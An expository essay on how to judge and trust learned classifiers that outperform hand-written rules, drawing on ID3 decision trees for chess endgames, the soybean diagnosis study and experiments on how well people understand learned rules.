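# Understanding and trusting learned classifiers that outperform hand-written rules

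## Learned classifiers, hand-written rules and why chess endgames test them well

A classifier is a procedure that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. Spam filters are classifiers, and so are checklists that sort patients by whether they need surgery. A classifier uses attributes, also called features, which are properties of a case such as a patient's temperature or a message's sender. People can write its rules by hand, or a machine can derive them from examples that are already classified, a process called induction.

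Machine-derived rules sometimes outperform the best hand-written ones, and sometimes nobody can follow them. A classifier is opaque if people cannot understand how it reaches its answers, even when they can see all of it. Whoever is responsible for an opaque classifier can either use it as it is, relying on evidence that its answers are right, or restructure it until people can follow it, which takes work and may reduce its performance. Between 1979 and 1988, a group of researchers studied this choice using chess endgames, positions in which only a few pieces remain on the board.

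One of them, Donald Michie of the Turing Institute, held that a system which decides well but cannot explain itself in terms an expert can relate to may be a product of great value, but is not an expert system. This definition leaves open whether to use such a system. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, gave a practical reason for caution. In 1975 productivity at the Hoogovens hot strip steel mill dropped abruptly, and suspicion fell on a newly installed, highly automated control system. An 18-month study found that the operators did not fully understand the control programs and held back until something was clearly going wrong. They then intervened too late, and output fell below that of mills with traditional controls. The programs had not been induced from examples, so the case is evidence about opacity in general. Shapiro also recognised that refusing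 advanced automation in air traffic control or a nuclear power station might itself lead to deaths.

### Why people turned to induction

An expert system is a program that aims to match or outdo human specialists at a skilled decision and to explain its decisions on request. To build the early ones, a programmer called a knowledge engineer interviewed a specialist, turned the answers into rules and pointed out inconsistencies. This was slow. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, put the typical yield at a few rules per working day, for tasks that might need hundreds or thousands of them, and Shapiro considered one debugged and installed rule a day adequate progress. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, called acquiring this knowledge the bottleneck problem.

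Longer interviews would not have solved this problem, because experts typically cannot describe their own reasoning. In Shapiro's example, a chemical company hires a specialist in mass spectra to interpret them, but the specialist may not be able to explain how to do it. Experts have largely forgotten how they learned their trade and now rely on a kind of intuition. The amount they know is a further obstacle. By one estimate, a chess grandmaster has stored some 50,000 patterns, while in 1983 the largest working rule collections built without induction held not much more than 2,000 rules. A pattern does not always correspond to exactly one rule, but writing 50,000 rules at one per working day would take about two hundred years.

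A chess master who cannot say in general what makes a position won can still classify a particular position as won, and can pick out instructive examples as a teacher does for an apprentice. Induction uses experts' ability to classify and choose examples, and does not require them to state a general rule.

### Three ways to be better

The claim that a learned classifier outperforms hand-written rules can mean that it is more accurate, runs faster, or takes less work to produce. Each of these needs its own evidence. A complete table of answers, for instance, is perfectly accurate but may take a lot of computation and storage.

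Shapiro describes Ryszard Michalski's work on diagnosing soybean diseases, in which an induced system cost much less to build than a comparable hand-built one and gave strikingly more accurate diagnoses. Plant experts could also understand its rules and check them in their heads, which shows that learned rules need not be opaque. In chess, the advantage was speed, with Quinlan's induced classifiers running about five times as efficiently as the best hand-written ones. Quinlan also mentions a letter in which Westinghouse Electric credited a commercial induction program with raising revenue by more than ten million dollars a year in a fuel-enrichment application. That figure does not separate the effects of accuracy, speed and cost.

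### How ID3 builds a decision tree

Ross Quinlan wrote the induction program ID3 in 1979, after Michie set him a chess problem. The program had to decide, from patterns on the board alone, whether a position with king and rook against king and knight was lost for the knight's side within a fixed number of ply. A ply is a single move by either player.

ID3 produces a decision tree, a classifier that tests one attribute, follows the branch for the value it finds, and repeats this until it reaches a leaf labelled with a class. Many trees usually fit the same examples. Quinlan preferred simple ones because he thought a simple tree is more likely to reflect some real structure in the problem, and so to classify new cases correctly. Generating every possible tree and picking the simplest is feasible only for small problems, so ID3 builds a single tree from the top down, choosing at each point the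 attribute that most reduces uncertainty about the class. The result is generally simple, though a simpler tree may exist.

The measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a set with *p* cases of one class and *n* of the other, the entropy in bits is

I(p, n) = −(p/(p+n)) log₂(p/(p+n)) − (n/(p+n)) log₂(n/(p+n))

Entropy is 0 when all the cases belong to one class and 1 when the two classes are equally common. Testing an attribute splits the set into subsets, one for each value of the attribute. The information gained by the split is the entropy of the whole set minus the average entropy of the subsets, weighted by subset size.

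A four-case example shows the arithmetic. The question is whether the black king can capture the white rook on the next move. A king can move one square in any direction, but not onto a square that an enemy piece attacks. The black king can therefore take the rook if it is next to the rook and the white king is not.

| Black king next to rook? | White king next to rook? | Can Black capture? |
|---|---|---|
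| yes | no | + |
| yes | yes | − |
| no | no | − |
| no | yes | − |

The set has one plus and three minuses, so its entropy is −¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾ = 0.811 bits. Splitting it on the position of the black king gives two "no" cases, both minus, with entropy 0, and two "yes" cases, one plus and one minus, with entropy 1. The average is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits, so the gain is 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. Splitting on the white king gives the same gain. In a tie, ID3 takes the attribute that the user listed first, here the black king.

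The "no" branch now holds only one class and becomes a leaf. The "yes" branch still holds both, so ID3 applies the same procedure to those two cases and splits them on the white king, after which every leaf holds one class. Written as a program, the tree is:

```
if the black king is next to the rook then
    if the white king is next to the rook then
        Black cannot capture
    else
        Black can capture
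else
    Black cannot capture
```

Quinlan illustrates ID3 with fourteen Saturday mornings, nine suitable for some activity and five not, which gives an entropy of 0.940 bits. Testing the outlook (sunny, overcast or rain) gains 0.246 bits, humidity 0.151, wind 0.048 and temperature 0.029, so ID3 tests the outlook first. All four overcast mornings are suitable, so that branch needs no further tests. ID3 then splits the sunny and rainy mornings separately.

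This calculation doesn't depend on what an attribute means to a person. In a medical problem studied by Ivan Bratko's group in Ljubljana, the gain measure selected the patient's age, divided into nine ranges, although specialists judged other attributes more relevant. The measure turned out to favour attributes with many values. The group then allowed only two-way splits. The new trees were smaller and more accurate, but people found them harder to understand because a single branch could group unrelated values.

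Quinlan added an outer loop to ID3 for large collections of examples. ID3 draws a random subset, called the window, and builds a tree that classifies it correctly. It then tests the tree on the remaining examples, adds some of any exceptions to the window, and builds a new tree, repeating until no exceptions remain. A few rounds were enough for collections of up to 30,000 examples with up to 50 attributes. The window can stay small because many examples are redundant. Shapiro used ID3 on the ending of king and pawn against king, which has 83,622 legal positions with Black to move. His attributes reduced these to 2,412 distinct combinations of values, and 304 examples were enough to produce a tree with no errors.

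The method fails when two examples have identical attribute values but different classes. Shapiro calls this a clash and gives the example of two long-legged, spotted, long-necked herbivores, only one of which is labelled a giraffe. No tree built on those four attributes can tell them apart. Either someone has misclassified an animal or the list needs another attribute, so the builder knows where to look for the fault.

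If a set of examples contains no clashes, the tree induced from it is guaranteed to classify those examples correctly. Its answers for other cases are only "informed conjecture", in Shapiro's phrase. A training set that includes every possible case removes this uncertainty, and small chess endgames can supply one.

### Where the right answers come from

Induction needs a source of correct classes, which Shapiro calls an oracle. The oracle can be a human expert or the outcome of an experiment. For endgames, it can also be an endgame database, a computed table that gives the true value of every position with a given set of pieces. The true value is the result if both players make the best possible moves.

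Working out such values by looking ahead is impractical even with three pieces. With king and pawn against king, White's longest win takes 38 ply and a player has about seven moves at each turn, so a full search would have to examine about 7³⁸ positions, or roughly 10³². Programmers therefore work backwards from positions whose result is obvious, such as those in which White can safely promote the pawn to a queen.

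The program begins by marking every decided position with Black to move as won for White. It then goes back one ply and marks every position from which White can move into a marked one, since White needs only one winning move. A position with Black to move is won for White only if all of Black's legal moves lose, so the program keeps a count of those moves for each position and lowers it by one whenever a move proves to lose. When the count falls to zero, it marks the position as won for White. The program repeats these steps until it finds nothing new to mark, and every position still unmarked is then "not won". Shapiro gave a figure of about 7.6 million look-ups for king and pawn against king.

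Even this kind of oracle can be wrong. Shapiro found a mistake in his database for king and pawn against king and rook, with the pawn one step from promotion, when he compared it with rules he had induced from examples supplied by chess players. In one position, White's pawn can capture the rook and promote, but a new queen or rook leaves Black with no legal move and not in check, which is a draw by stalemate, and a bishop or knight is too weak to win. The database listed the position as a win because Shapiro had assumed that White could always avoid stalemate by promoting to a rook instead of a queen. The comparison worked as a check because the rules and the database came from such different methods that they were unlikely to share an error.

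Databases have since grown to cover all endings with up to seven pieces completely, about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ legal positions. *Op1*, an announcement from the free chess site Lichess, describes a 63-tebibyte table for a subset of eight-piece endings. The table covers 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that arise in real games. Lichess does not expect full eight-piece tables soon. No table exists for the 32-piece opening position, so the method applies only to endgames.

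### What endgames make measurable

In most fields it is hard to measure a classifier's accuracy separately from how well people understand it. When a doctor disagrees with a diagnostic program, the program may be wrong, or the doctor may have failed to follow a correct line of reasoning, and often nobody can find out which. In chess endgames, a researcher can settle such disputes by looking up the position in a database. The researcher can also run a classifier on every legal position and count its errors, instead of estimating them from a sample. The same database can be used to mark the answers of people who have studied the classifier's rules and then tried to apply them to new positions. A classifier can score perfectly on one of these measures and very badly on the other.

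Chess is also a fair contest because people have studied it for centuries and recorded much of what they know. Shapiro compared it with school algebra, the travelling salesman problem, preparing abstracts, analytical chemistry and IQ tests. He found that only chess had exact rules, demanded the highest human ability in many kinds of thinking, and came with a large body of recorded knowledge and a numerical scale of performance. Researchers can also adjust the difficulty by removing pieces. King and pawn against king is almost trivial for a master, yet chess manuals contained only fragmentary and vague rules for it. The masters Shapiro consulted thought that no person could ever write a complete set of rules for his ending with the rook.

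Endgame data are unusually clean, however, because every attribute has an exact value, while medical records contain faulty measurements and wrong diagnoses. Quinlan tested how much this matters on a chess task with 551 distinct cases and 39 attributes, by replacing values with random ones in both the training examples and the test cases. The trees misclassified 11.9% of cases when every attribute value had a 5% chance of being replaced, and 2.6% when only the classes were corrupted at that rate. A tree that makes no errors on an endgame database may therefore do noticeably worse on records compiled by hand.

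## Showing that the learned classifier is better: the rook against knight experiments

In Quinlan's chess problem, White has a king and rook and Black has a king and knight. White wins by giving checkmate or by safely capturing the knight, since a king and rook can force mate against a lone king. A position is lost in 2 ply if it is Black's turn and, whatever Black plays, White can reply with checkmate or a safe capture of the knight. A position is lost in 3 ply if it is White's turn and White has a move that leaves Black lost in 2 ply.

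A chess program would normally answer such questions by minimax search, which tries every move and every reply to the required depth. Quinlan's decision trees had to give the same answers without searching.

### From positions to descriptions

Quinlan started with smaller problems. For one of them, with 647 cases, Gaines reduced ID3's tree to a short rule in *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*. Black is lost only if the rook bears on both the black king and the knight along one line, and the black king can neither capture the rook nor protect the knight. The black king can capture the rook if it is next to the rook and the white king is not. It can protect the knight if it is within two squares of the knight and the white king is not next to the knight. A program can apply this rule by checking a few distances and lines.

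The attributes for such problems can be very simple. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Chess (King-Rook vs. King-Knight)* (1988) lists attributes for positions in which the rook pins the knight to its king. They include the distance between two pieces (1, 2 or more than 2), whether two pieces share a diagonal, and whether a piece is in a corner, on an edge or in the open.

A tree must treat all positions with the same attribute values alike. A good set of attributes therefore groups together as many positions as possible without grouping a lost position with a safe one. Quinlan tried two sets on the 2-ply question and one on the 3-ply question.

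| Question | Positions | Attributes | Distinct descriptions | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in 2 ply, first set | 1.8 million | 25 | just under 30,000 | 334 |
| Lost in 2 ply, second set | 1.8 million | 23 | 428 | 83 |
| Lost in 3 ply | 1.4 million | 49 | 715 | 177 |

A description covered about 60 positions on average with the first set of attributes and about 4,200 with the second, and the tree shrank to a quarter of its former size. The induction program was the same both times, so the improvement came from the attributes, which Quinlan had chosen. The 49 yes-or-no attributes for the 3-ply question allow more than 500 trillion combinations, of which only 715 occur on the board.

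### How much faster the trees were

Quinlan timed the trees against minimax search and a specialised search, a hand-written program that used knowledge of this ending to avoid unnecessary work. For the 2-ply question, he also timed a lookup in a stored table. The figures are average times per position in milliseconds.

| Method | Lost in 2 ply | Lost in 3 ply |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax search | 7.67 | 285.0 |
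| Hand-written specialised search | 1.42 | 17.5 |
| Look-up | 1.12 | – |
| Tree, first set of attributes | 1.37 | – |
| Tree, second set of attributes | 0.96 | – |
| Tree, 49 attributes | – | 3.4 |

The claim that the induced classifiers ran five times as fast as the best hand-written ones holds only for the 3-ply question, where the ratio is 17.5 to 3.4. On the 2-ply question, the second tree was about one and a half times as fast as the specialised search. The first tree was only 4% faster than that search, and slower than look-up. The 3-ply tree was 84 times as fast as minimax search, but this is a weak comparison because minimax uses no knowledge of the ending.

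The learned tree's speed advantage grew with depth. Going from 2 to 3 ply multiplied the time for minimax search by 37 and for the specialised search by 12, but the 3-ply tree took only three and a half times as long as the better 2-ply tree. Two depths are too few to establish a trend, and the 3-ply problem also needed twice as many attributes.

Quinlan wrote the specialised searches himself and aimed to polish them as much as the programs that computed the attributes. This avoids a common unfairness, in which a skilled team's new program is compared with a careless version of the old one. But the result still depends on one programmer's ability at two different tasks. A better chess programmer might have written a faster search, though this would be less likely to overturn a fivefold lead than a lead of one and a half times.

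He used 1,000 test positions for the timings, which is enough for a stable average, but that average depends on which positions are in the sample. On the 2-ply question, Black is to move. A search can stop as soon as it finds one safe move, but it must refute every move to prove that Black is lost, so more lost positions would slow it down. On the 3-ply question, White is to move and a search can stop at the first winning move, so more lost positions would tend to speed it up. The mix of positions might affect the trees quite differently.

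Comparing speed alone also favours methods that use a lot of memory. A table with one bit for each of the 1.8 million positions takes up about 225 kilobytes, which was substantial for a computer in 1979. If running time is multiplied by memory, a small tree can beat a table even when their times are close. However, the tree's memory has to include the programs that compute its attributes. If these were much larger than the specialised search, the tree's fivefold lead would shrink on this combined measure.

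### How much of the work people did

Finding the attributes for the 3-ply question took about two man-months. Whenever two positions had the same attribute values but belonged to different classes, somebody had to work out what distinguished them and write a program to detect it. ID3 then chose which attributes to test and in what order.

The experiment therefore compared two ways of using a programmer's knowledge of chess. The programmer decided what to look for in both cases, but decided how to combine it only in the specialised search. The programs produced with ID3 were faster, but the timings don't show whether they took less work to produce. Comparing the work would also require a record of the hours spent on the specialised search, including any time spent improving it.

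### An exact tree with misleading labels

Quinlan pointed out that a tree can still be exact even if one of its attributes was programmed wrongly. ID3 uses the values that the attribute's program produces, not the attribute's name. If those values still separate the lost positions from the safe ones, the tree will classify every position correctly.

The small tree for capturing a rook, described earlier, tests whether the black king is next to the rook and then whether the white king is. Suppose a bug makes the program for the second attribute return "no" when the white king is next to the rook and "yes" when it is not. The information gain is unchanged, because the same cases fall into the same two groups. ID3 builds a tree of the same shape with the two branches exchanged, and the tree still gives the right answer every time. But a person who reads it will wrongly conclude that Black can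 capture a protected rook and cannot capture an unprotected one.

Some bugs are discovered because they cause clashes. The others are harmless only while the faulty program stays in use. If a later programmer corrects the attribute to match its name, the tree will start to make mistakes. A perfect score on the complete database is therefore evidence about the tree and the attribute programs together, and does not show that the attribute names are accurate. Inaccurate names could mislead anyone who hopes to learn chess from the tree, although experts who tried to read it had trouble for other reasons too.

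Verhoef and Wesselius (1987) re-examined the 2-ply study. They defined some of the attributes more precisely, found that others were sometimes irrelevant, and removed errors from the tree. Their corrections show why people other than the original programmer should be able to rebuild a classifier from its written description.

### Summarising known cases and predicting new ones

Quinlan's trees were exact because ID3 had access to every position. Rules induced from a complete table summarise it without generalising, as Chakrabarti (2009) illustrates in *Simple data mining examples and datasets* with a table of contact-lens prescriptions that lists every possible combination of attributes. Likewise, a tree built from a complete endgame database is in effect a compressed copy of the answers. This compression made the chess programs fast, but it provides no evidence about how well a learned classifier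 will handle cases that nobody has yet classified.

To measure how well a tree classifies new cases, a researcher has to withhold some cases from training. Quinlan did this with the 715 descriptions for the 3-ply question. Trees built from a random 20% of them (143 descriptions) correctly classified over 84% of the rest. Always choosing the more common of the two classes would have been right about 65% of the time, so the trees had clearly found real regularities. But they still misclassified up to 16% of the unseen descriptions, while the tree built from all 715 made no errors.

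The version with 551 descriptions, which Quinlan also used to test the effect of faulty data, gave almost the same accuracy. In a simpler version, with 1,987 descriptions and a correct tree of only 48 nodes, a 20% sample was enough for 98% accuracy. So the accuracy we can expect from a sample depends heavily on how complicated the true rule is, which people usually do not know in advance.

These percentages also weight every description equally, although some descriptions cover many more positions than others. The trees' accuracy on positions drawn at random would be higher than 84% if they failed mostly on rare descriptions, and lower if they failed mostly on common ones.

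### The soybean study

*Knowledge acquisition by encoding expert rules versus computer induction from examples* (Michalski and Chilausky, 1999), a reprint of a 1980 study, tested prediction directly on soybean diseases. It compared rules written from experts' accounts with rules induced from diagnosed plants. The study covered 15 diseases and described each plant by 35 attributes, such as the month, the rainfall and the condition of the leaves. An induction program called AQ11 learned from 290 cases. The test used another 340 cases, with plant pathologists' diagnoses as the correct answers.

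Both sets of rules gave scores rather than simple yes-or-no answers. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) describes the scoring. In an expert-written rule, a main group of symptoms carried 80% of the weight and a confirming group carried 20%. In one example, a plant with all the main signs of powdery mildew and one of the two confirming signs scored 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 for that disease and 0.79 for downy mildew. The program ranked the highest-scoring disease first and listed any other within 0.2 of it as an alternative, so here it would diagnose powdery mildew and mention downy mildew.

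| Result on 340 cases | Expert-written rules | Induced rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease ranked first or listed as an alternative | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Diagnoses per case | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The induced rules ranked the correct disease first in about 88 more cases than the expert-written rules did. The gap shrinks from 26 percentage points to 3 if the correct disease counts anywhere on the list, because the expert-written rules usually included it but often failed to put it first. A grower who wants a single diagnosis would care about the larger gap, but a pathologist who will examine the plant anyway might care more about the smaller one.

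Pathologists' diagnoses defined the correct answers, so the test measured agreement with experts. Rules based on expert diagnoses matched those of the experts better than rules based on what experts said about their methods. This fits the earlier observation that experts can classify cases more reliably than they can explain how they do it.

Michalski and colleagues experimented to find the scoring method and minimum score that worked best for each set of rules, which was fair to the expert-written rules. But if the researchers used the 340 test cases to choose these settings, both sets of results are somewhat too high.

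Ben-David and Mandel (1995) raised a more serious objection in *Classification Accuracy*. Experts had already given AQ11 some knowledge of the subject, so the study compared expert knowledge plus examples with expert knowledge alone. The result still supports using induction, but it does not show how well induction works without expert knowledge.

Ben-David and Mandel ran their own experiment without such help. Fourteen business students graded up to a hundred imaginary lecturers on a five-point scale, using four attributes such as teaching method and attitude to students. They then wrote down rules for how they had decided. For each student, several learning methods trained on 70% of the grades and predicted the other 30%. The average squared error was 0.319 for neural networks and 1.269 for the students' own rules, and the networks did better for all fourteen students. However, the students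 were not experts, and they couldn't revise their rules after seeing the mistakes, as developers of a real expert system would normally do many times.

Later work on the soybean data supports the high score of the induced rules and casts some doubt on the low score of the expert-written ones. *Large Soybean Database* (1988), the notes to a public copy of the data, reports that a different learning program scored 97.1% on 340 test cases after training on 290. Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham could not reproduce the published results for the expert-written rules on the public data, even for simple rules. Bloedorn (1992), in *Soybean data explanation*, forwarded Edwards's notes to the archive that held the data.

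Edwards found that the public copy differed from the original and contained contradictions. In 144 cases, a plant with a normal stem was also recorded as having "stem lodging", which means that the stem had fallen over. Edwards concluded that somebody had exchanged the codes for "yes" and "no". This is the same kind of error as the chess programmer's mislabelled attribute, but in a real data set. A learner trained on the reversed values learns the reversed rule and loses no accuracy, while an expert's rule about fallen stems picks out the wrong plants.

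In Edwards's tests, correcting this and some smaller contradictions removed 73 false diagnoses of brown stem rot, the only disease whose expert-written rule mentioned lodging. The average rate of correct identification rose only from 82.9% to 83.0%, so the error cannot account for a gap of 26 points. Other discrepancies remained. For example, the expert-written rule for rhizoctonia root rot required below-normal rainfall, but all ten cases in the public data had above-normal rainfall. Either the rule or the data must be wrong, and a test that only counts errors would count the mismatch as the rule's error.

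### Checks for a claim of superiority

The chess and soybean studies suggest checking whether the hand-written rules were as good as they could reasonably have been before accepting that a learned classifier is better. Ideally, someone who wants the rules to win should write them, see their errors on a separate set of cases and have time to correct them. The comparison should also include a simple statistical method. In Ben-David and Mandel's experiment, ordinary regression had an average squared error of 0.533, slightly below the 0.551 of a purpose-built learning program called OLM. Both did better than the students' rules, so OLM's advantage over those rules did not show that the more elaborate program was needed.

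The test cases must not appear in the training set. The UCI Machine Learning Repository distributes a program that generates rook against knight examples, and about 370 of the first 1,000 it produced were duplicates. If a researcher divides such a collection at random, many test cases will also be in the training set, and the score will partly measure memorization. Removing duplicates before dividing the collection solves this. But even a random sample without duplicates may contain none of the rare cases on which a classifier fails.

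Test conditions should resemble those in which people will use the classifier. When Quinlan added a high level of random errors to the attributes of the test cases, a perfect tree built from clean data did worse than an imperfect tree built from similarly corrupted data. Cleaning the training records can therefore make a classifier less accurate in daily use if the records there contain many errors.

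A classifier can score perfectly even when an attribute's name misdescribes what it computes, so the names need a separate check. A second programmer can rewrite each attribute from its written definition and compare the values on a sample of cases. Any hand-written rule that fails on nearly every case of a class is also worth examining, because the cause may be a reversed or miscoded attribute.

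Finally, a comparison of the work needed to learn a classifier and to write rules by hand should count the hours people spent on both, including the time needed to devise attributes and classify examples. Most of Ben-David and Mandel's students graded their lecturers in under twenty minutes but needed more than an hour to write their rules. The attributes in that experiment were ready-made, whereas devising the attributes was most of the work for Quinlan's 3-ply tree.

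## Testing whether people can understand the classifier

A classifier can pass all of these checks and still be opaque. Whether people understand it depends on what we ask them to do. Someone who reads the two-question tree for capturing a rook can see both questions and their order, and can follow the tree for a given position while looking at it. They may also be able to apply it from memory. And they may know why it works, which here means knowing that a king cannot capture a protected piece.

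A person who can trace the parts of a tiny decision tree can also understand the whole tree, but this may not be true of a larger one. *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations* (Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai, 2020) gives the example of a tree with hundreds of nodes. A person can trace any small part of it but cannot understand the whole. Even a single branch with 50 conditions is hard to analyse.

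People can also apply a rule correctly without knowing why it works. A doctor might understand every condition in a rule, use it on new patients and see that it is accurate, but know of no medical explanation for it. Kovalerchuk and colleagues call such a model explainable but not explained. Kepler's laws of planetary motion similarly fitted the observations before there was a theory to explain them.

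Seeing a model can even mislead people. Some models multiply each attribute by a number and add up the results. If someone records an object's length in metres instead of decimetres, the number for length must be ten times as large to give the same answers. A reader who compares the numbers may then think length matters more than the object's weight, although the model classifies every object as before.

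Shapiro called a representation "brain-compatible" if a person can both understand it and check it by mentally applying it to any example. In his view, some computer programs of the early 1980s failed the first requirement and almost all failed the second. The definition does not specify who the person is, how long they may study or how many mistakes they may make.

Shapiro asked one expert, the chess master Danny Kopec, about three styles of explanation. Shapiro's program for king and pawn against king and rook could explain a classification as a nested series of questions and answers, as a list of conclusions with the reasons for each, or as a shorter list that left out tests that had not affected the result. Kopec liked the shortened list best and the nested questions least. However, he had supplied examples for the same project, so he was not an outsider, and his preferences do not show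 whether he could use the explanations.

### The human window

Michie and Johnston (1984), in *The Creative Computer*, arrange programs for the same task by how much they store and how much they calculate. At one extreme, a look-up table stores every answer and calculates almost nothing. At the other, a full search stores little and works out everything. Michie's "human window" is the narrow band in between, containing programs that people could follow because they need no more memory or calculation than a person can manage.

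Their example of a look-up table is one that Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented at a conference in Toronto in 1977. It covered about four million chess positions with king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen can nearly always win, and chess masters normally do so against human opponents. Two international masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, repeatedly failed to beat the table, although every position they faced was a win for them. The table's moves kept separating the rook from its king, which players learn never to do. Berliner and Day wanted to know the idea behind this defence, but Thompson could not tell them, because the table contained only positions and moves.

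A full search has the opposite problem. It can print every line of play it examined, but the printout might contain a million positions or more. In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, Van Emden and Vellino compare the two extremes by whether a person can carry out the program and whether a person can make sense of it. Anyone could look up moves in a printed table, as in a telephone directory, but the table would give no reasons for them. People can make sense of the rules of chess, but nobody can search more than a few moves ahead by hand. On their account, the human window is the range of programs that people can both carry out and make sense of.

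A program might fall within this range by grouping positions that require the same move under a description players recognise. It might also divide the ending into stages, each with its own goal, and search only as far as the next goal. If there were very many stages, a person could understand each one but still not be able to use the whole program.

Van Emden and Vellino also argue that programs between the extremes would be the cheapest to run if computers came in every size and price. But even the cheapest computers can store Thompson's whole table, so programmers have little financial reason to aim for the human window.

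The idea is hard to use as a test because nobody has defined the window's limits in units of memory or calculation. A program can also avoid both extremes and still be impossible to follow. Quinlan's decision trees needed no search and far less memory than a complete table, yet one of them became the standard example of an opaque classifier.

### A correct tree that defeated a chess master

Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, describes a chess master who looked at Quinlan's 177-node classification tree for positions lost in 3 ply. The tree was fast and made no errors, but the master could make no sense of any part of it. Michie described the experience as "just a total blackout". Yet chess masters can classify such positions themselves in up to half a minute, and only occasionally get one wrong.

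Quinlan repeated the story in 1991, in a passage that Gaines quotes. Quinlan cited a 1986 work by Michie and referred to "human chess experts", whereas Michie's earlier account mentions only "the chess master". He also agreed with Michie that a structure nobody can absorb does not count as knowledge.

The evidence for this story is thin. Michie does not report how long the master studied the tree, whether anyone explained the 49 attributes, or what the master had to do with it. Nobody scored the master's understanding or compared the tree with another way of presenting the same rule. Michie adds that his group in Edinburgh repeatedly saw the same thing with other chess material, and that industrial colleagues saw it in circuit-board fault finding and process control. A single bad day is therefore an unlikely explanation, but we still do not know what made the trees hard to understand. The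 cause might have been their size, unfamiliar attributes, or the order of the tests, which ID3 chose for information gain rather than to make sense to a reader. The master might still have been able to follow the tree for one position at a time.

Size is unlikely to be the only reason a classifier is hard to understand. In 1977 Don Beal wrote an exceptionally fast program that decides whether a position with king and pawn against king is won or drawn. It was a table of only 48 rules, which Shapiro described as correct but completely opaque to anyone who inspected them. In the same year Max Bramer, who was both the programmer and the chess expert, wrote a program of about 20 rules that chose White's best move in the same ending. He found the rules by examining his own thinking. Shapiro found the account of this ending in Averbakh and Maizelis's chess textbook lucid, and complete for a human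 player, but a programmer would have to fill in many details before a computer could play correctly.

Shapiro's verdict on Beal's table is also an opinion rather than a test result, but it is a reason to be careful with the common assumption that a short set of symbolic rules must be understandable. Gaines, for example, describes compact graphs of rules and exceptions as smaller than the equivalent trees "and hence easier to understand". One of these graphs classifies a position as safe by default, lost if certain conditions hold, safe again if another condition also holds, and lost again if yet another does. A reader has to keep track of three reversals, and only an experiment with readers could show whether the graph is easier to use than the tree.

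### Following a classifier that stays in view

Huysmans and colleagues (2011) later ran such experiments, giving people the same kinds of classification problem with decision tables, decision trees or written rules. People answered more accurately, faster and with more confidence when they used the tables. The format therefore matters even when the content is the same, and a tree is not always the best choice.

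Piltaver and colleagues (2016) varied the shape of decision trees and collected answers to 98 questions from 69 people. How far down the tree a person had to go to answer a question mattered most. A large tree can therefore be easy to use if most cases reach a leaf after a few tests, and the total number of nodes is a poor guide to ease of use on its own.

Lage and colleagues (2019) studied sets of if-then rules, varying their length, the number of times a condition was repeated, and the number of new concepts that readers had to learn from definitions. New concepts slowed people down the most. Breaking a long rule into named parts could therefore slow readers down, even if the names make the whole easier to grasp.

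In these experiments, people could look at the classifier while they answered. This setup suits a clinic where staff keep a checklist on the wall, but is less suitable for an operator who must notice within seconds that an automatic system has gone wrong, or for anyone who hopes to learn a skill from the classifier.

### A measurable definition

Kovalerchuk and colleagues summarise three criteria for machine learning that Michie proposed in 1988. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions become more accurate with more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also express what it has learned in symbolic form. The ultra-strong criterion requires it to teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than people who have studied only the training data.

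Quinlan's tree meets the strong criterion, since anyone can print it and read its tests. If Michie's account is right, the tree would probably fail the ultra-strong criterion. A researcher can check the strong criterion by looking at the program's output, but has to test people to check the ultra-strong one.

Muggleton and colleagues made the ultra-strong criterion measurable in 2018. They defined a rule's comprehensibility for a given population as the mean accuracy with which people can use it to classify new cases after studying it briefly, without seeing it again. They defined inspection time as the average time people study the rule before using it. Two rules with the same comprehensibility may differ greatly in inspection time, so a report should give both.

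To find out whether the rule helped, the researcher also needs a control group that sees only the examples. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) defines the explanatory effect as the accuracy of people who saw an explanation minus the accuracy of people who did not. It calls a positive effect beneficial and a negative one harmful.

Suppose 40 people learn to classify chess positions as won or not won. They all study the same 12 classified positions for the same length of time, and a random half also see the rule. The researcher then takes away the study materials and gives each person ten new positions to classify, five of which are won.

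| Group | Material studied | Correct answers out of 200 | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Examples only | 124 | 62% |
| Rule | Examples and rule | 156 | 78% |

The comprehensibility of the rule is 78%, and its explanatory effect is 78 − 62 = 16 percentage points. If the control group had scored 80% instead of 62%, the comprehensibility would still be 78%, but the explanatory effect would be −2 points. The score of 78% would then show only that the task was easy to learn from examples.

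Part of the difference may be due to chance. If individual scores in each group have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the difference is √(15²/20 + 15²/20), or about 4.7 points. A 95% confidence interval for the effect then runs from about 6 to 26 points. With only five people in each group and the same averages, the interval would run from about −6 to 38, and the researcher could not exclude the possibility that the rule did harm.

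The measure also needs a standard for correct answers. If a classifier is wrong on 10% of cases, a person who applies its rule perfectly will score 90% against the truth and 100% against the classifier's answers. The first score measures how useful the rule is to people, and the second measures how well they have learned it. The two scores are the same for an endgame classifier that makes no errors.

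### When explanations help and when they harm

Muggleton and colleagues were also the first to demonstrate that a program could meet the ultra-strong criterion. They used inductive logic programming, which learns rules in formal logic from examples and background knowledge. People who saw the learned rules classified new cases more accurately than people who had only the examples. The tasks involved simple relations between things, so the result doesn't show how far such teaching extends.

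Ai and colleagues then tried to teach strategies for noughts and crosses. Explanations had no consistent effect in three trials, with London undergraduates, German schoolchildren and online workers. The researchers thought that many adults already played too well to improve and that the children had too much information to take in. They therefore disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These winning combinations exactly match the lines in noughts and crosses, but few people notice.

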